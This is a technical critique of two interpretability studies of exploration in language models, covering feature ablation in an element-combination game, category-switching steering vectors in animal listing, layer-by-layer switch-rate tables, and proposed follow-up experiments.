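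However, being able to predict a choice from layer 1 doesn't mean that the model has made the choice there. At that layer, the activation at an element's name mostly reflects which word it is. If Llama often uses water, the word "water" is enough to predict many of its choices. The same problem affects uncertainty. The four starting elements are available from the first attempt, so Llama has probably used them more than most others. A feature that responds only to those four words would then correlate with uncertainty without counting how often each element has been used.

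The model may also use a signal at a different layer from the one where it is strongest. For example, if the correlation with empowerment were 0.50 at layer 20 and 0.55 at layer 72, the model could use nearly the same information at layer 20. A signal that peaks at layer 2 can stay in the residual stream and affect the choice at layer 60.

One of the researchers' own experiments contradicts the idea that the 70B model's choice is already final by layer 72. Setting the empowerment feature to zero at that layer reduced the model's reliance on empowerment even further. If the choice had been final by then, the change should have made no difference. In the 8B model, setting the empowerment feature to zero had little effect.

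Switching off the uncertainty feature in the 70B model made most of its answers invalid, so the researchers couldn't fit the regression. The feature clearly matters for the task, but this result doesn't show that it controls exploration. In the 8B model, the same intervention lowered both the uncertainty weight and the score. Switching off an unrelated feature in the same layer would help show whether the effect was specific to uncertainty.

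The researchers also tried to improve the 70B model's exploration by strengthening or weakening the two features, without success. Even small changes to the uncertainty feature severely damaged its play. Multiplying the empowerment feature by 1.5 barely changed the score, and multiplying it by other factors lowered the score.

They conclude that the limit may come from the way language models generate text one token at a time. But DeepSeek-R1 also generates text this way, and it beat people. One difference is that it writes much more before it chooses. Written reasoning could solve the timing problem, because a model can write down what it computes in its last layers, and its first layers can then process those words when it produces the next token. DeepSeek-R1's reasoning went back and forth between possible combinations and past attempts, while GPT-4o moved quickly to a final choice. This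 fits the hypothesis that written reasoning helps, but the two models differ in too many other ways to isolate its effect.

Activation patching could test the hypothesis more directly. A researcher would take two games in which Llama chooses different elements and, one layer at a time, copy the activation from one game into the other at the position where the answer begins. If copying at layer 10 is enough to transfer the choice, Llama chooses early. If no copy before layer 70 transfers it, Llama chooses late, and there must be some other reason it doesn't use empowerment.

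### Building a direction for switching category

Models that list animals also have to come up with their own options. Leckie and colleagues count a switch when an animal shares no category with the one before it. An alligator is both a reptile and a water animal, so going from alligator to shark is not a switch. To get a steering vector, they trained a classifier on 100 lists from each model to predict an upcoming switch. They used principal component analysis to reduce each activation vector to 30 numbers before training, then converted the classifier's weights back into a direction d in the full activation space.

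The classifier was tested on categories it had not seen in training, to check that it had not just learned the names of certain categories. At layer 26 of Gemma 2 9B, it scored a randomly chosen switch higher than a randomly chosen continuation 72% of the time.

During a new list, they changed the activations h at one layer:

h → h + s·r·d

Here r is the typical length of the activation vector at that layer, and s was 0.5 or −0.5 for every model except Qwen, where it was 0.1 or −0.1. A change half as long as the activation is large, so the comparison with random directions is essential.

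### Steering depends on the layer

The table shows how steering at different layers changed Gemma 2 9B's switch rate, which was 29% without steering.

| Layer | Direction added | Random direction added | Direction subtracted | Random direction subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 75% | 34% | 62% | 46% |
| 26 | 70% | 29% | 7% | 32% |
| 34 | 35% | 22% | 17% | 31% |
| 40 | 32% | 29% | 29% | 29% |

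Layer 26 gives the clearest result. At layer 20, both adding and subtracting the direction raised the switch rate, so the direction doesn't simply turn switching up or down there. At layer 40, neither change had much effect, even though the classifiers predicted upcoming switches about equally well throughout the network. This is direct evidence that being able to read a signal at a layer doesn't mean changing it there will alter the choice.

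A change at layer 40 can still affect which animal the model names next. In another experiment, Leckie and colleagues built vectors from the names of animals in a target category, such as sea animals. When they added these vectors at layer 40 of Gemma's 42 layers, the next animal came from the target category in up to 68% of trials, though vectors of this kind probably raise the logits of those names almost directly.

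Llama 3.1 8B was harder to steer. Its normal switch rate was 32%. Adding the switching direction at layer 14 raised this to 63%, but adding a random direction raised it to 60%. At layer 20, the random direction raised it to 56% and the switching direction to only 42%. Steering strongly in any direction may make the list less coherent, which produces more jumps between categories.

The switching direction differed most clearly from a random direction in Llama at layer 6, where adding it raised the switch rate to 66%, compared with 37% for the random direction. Subtracting it gave 43%, which was significantly lower than the 67% for the random direction but still higher than the rate without steering. At the best layer for reducing switches, the rate fell only to 28%.

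Random directions also differed a lot from one another. At layer 14 of Gemma 2 2B, adding a random direction gave a switch rate of 23%, while subtracting one gave 64%. With many random directions, these averages should be nearly equal, because the opposite of a random direction is also a random direction. The controls therefore probably used very few. The paper's significance tests don't account for this, because they count individual animals, not directions. The result for Gemma 2 9B at layer 26 is still convincing, because random directions gave rates between 22% and 46% across all the layers tested in that model.

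A low switch rate can come from repetition rather than a more thorough search of a category. In one printed list, apparently from Gemma with the direction subtracted, the model kept repeating cow, pig, goat and other farm animals. The prompt asked for as many different animals as possible, so the repeats didn't help. Counting the distinct animals in each list would show whether steering ever improved the search.

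### Switching category and switching arm

Leckie and colleagues use foraging to compare switching categories with exploration. An animal feeding on a patch of berries should leave when the patch runs low and it can expect to do better elsewhere. To look for something similar in language models, they used the Jacobian lens, a tool that estimates from a middle layer which words a model is inclined to produce. Among the 25 strongest words, they counted the animals from the current category that the model had not yet named. A switch to another category became more likely as this count fell. In every model they tested this way except Qwen, the count at some layers predicted switches better than the total number of animals left in the category did.

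This supports the comparison with foraging, but a greedy rule would produce the same pattern. Suppose a model scores dolphin at 9, shark at 8, whale at 7, cow at 6 and pig at 5, and always names the highest-scoring animal it hasn't named yet. It lists the three sea animals and then switches to cow because the sea animals have run out, without representing any uncertainty about farm animals.

In a bandit task, both a greedy player and one following UCB1 use rewards to decide when to switch arms. A model listing animals gets no reward after "shark" that it could use to judge whether sea animals are still a good choice. At most, switching to a new category might help it name more animals.

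| Task | What counts as exploring | What the player finds out | How it can happen without seeking information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit | Choosing a rarely tried arm | More about the arm's average reward | Noise in the choice |
| Combining elements | Using a rarely used element | Whether one pair works | Picking pairs at random |
| Listing animals | Naming an animal from a new category | Nothing, as there is no feedback | The current category runs out |

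### Testing one direction in both kinds of task

Neither study tested whether the same direction affects choices in both a bandit and a task without listed arms. Leckie and colleagues leave testing their direction in other tasks to future work. The EAST vector worked with both buttons and slot machines, but those were two wordings of the same bandit.

If the switching direction changed choices in a bandit, the reason might have little to do with exploration. Leckie and colleagues found that the models gave the next animal a lower probability when it was a switch, so the direction may partly represent a more even spread of probability over possible next words. Adding it in a bandit could then make the probabilities of choosing each arm more even, without favouring the less certain arm. This could also explain the effect of the EAST vector.

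Llama 3.1 8B would be a good model for a first test, because both studies used it. Its uncertainty signal in the element game peaked at layer 7, and the switching direction had its clearest effect at layer 6. Researchers could build the uncertainty and switching directions at the same layer, check whether they point the same way, and add each one in the other task and in a bandit with hand-written histories. One study recorded activations at the names of the available elements, and the other recorded them just before the next animal. Because this difference could hide a signal that the tasks share, the test should also build both directions at the position where the model is about to answer.
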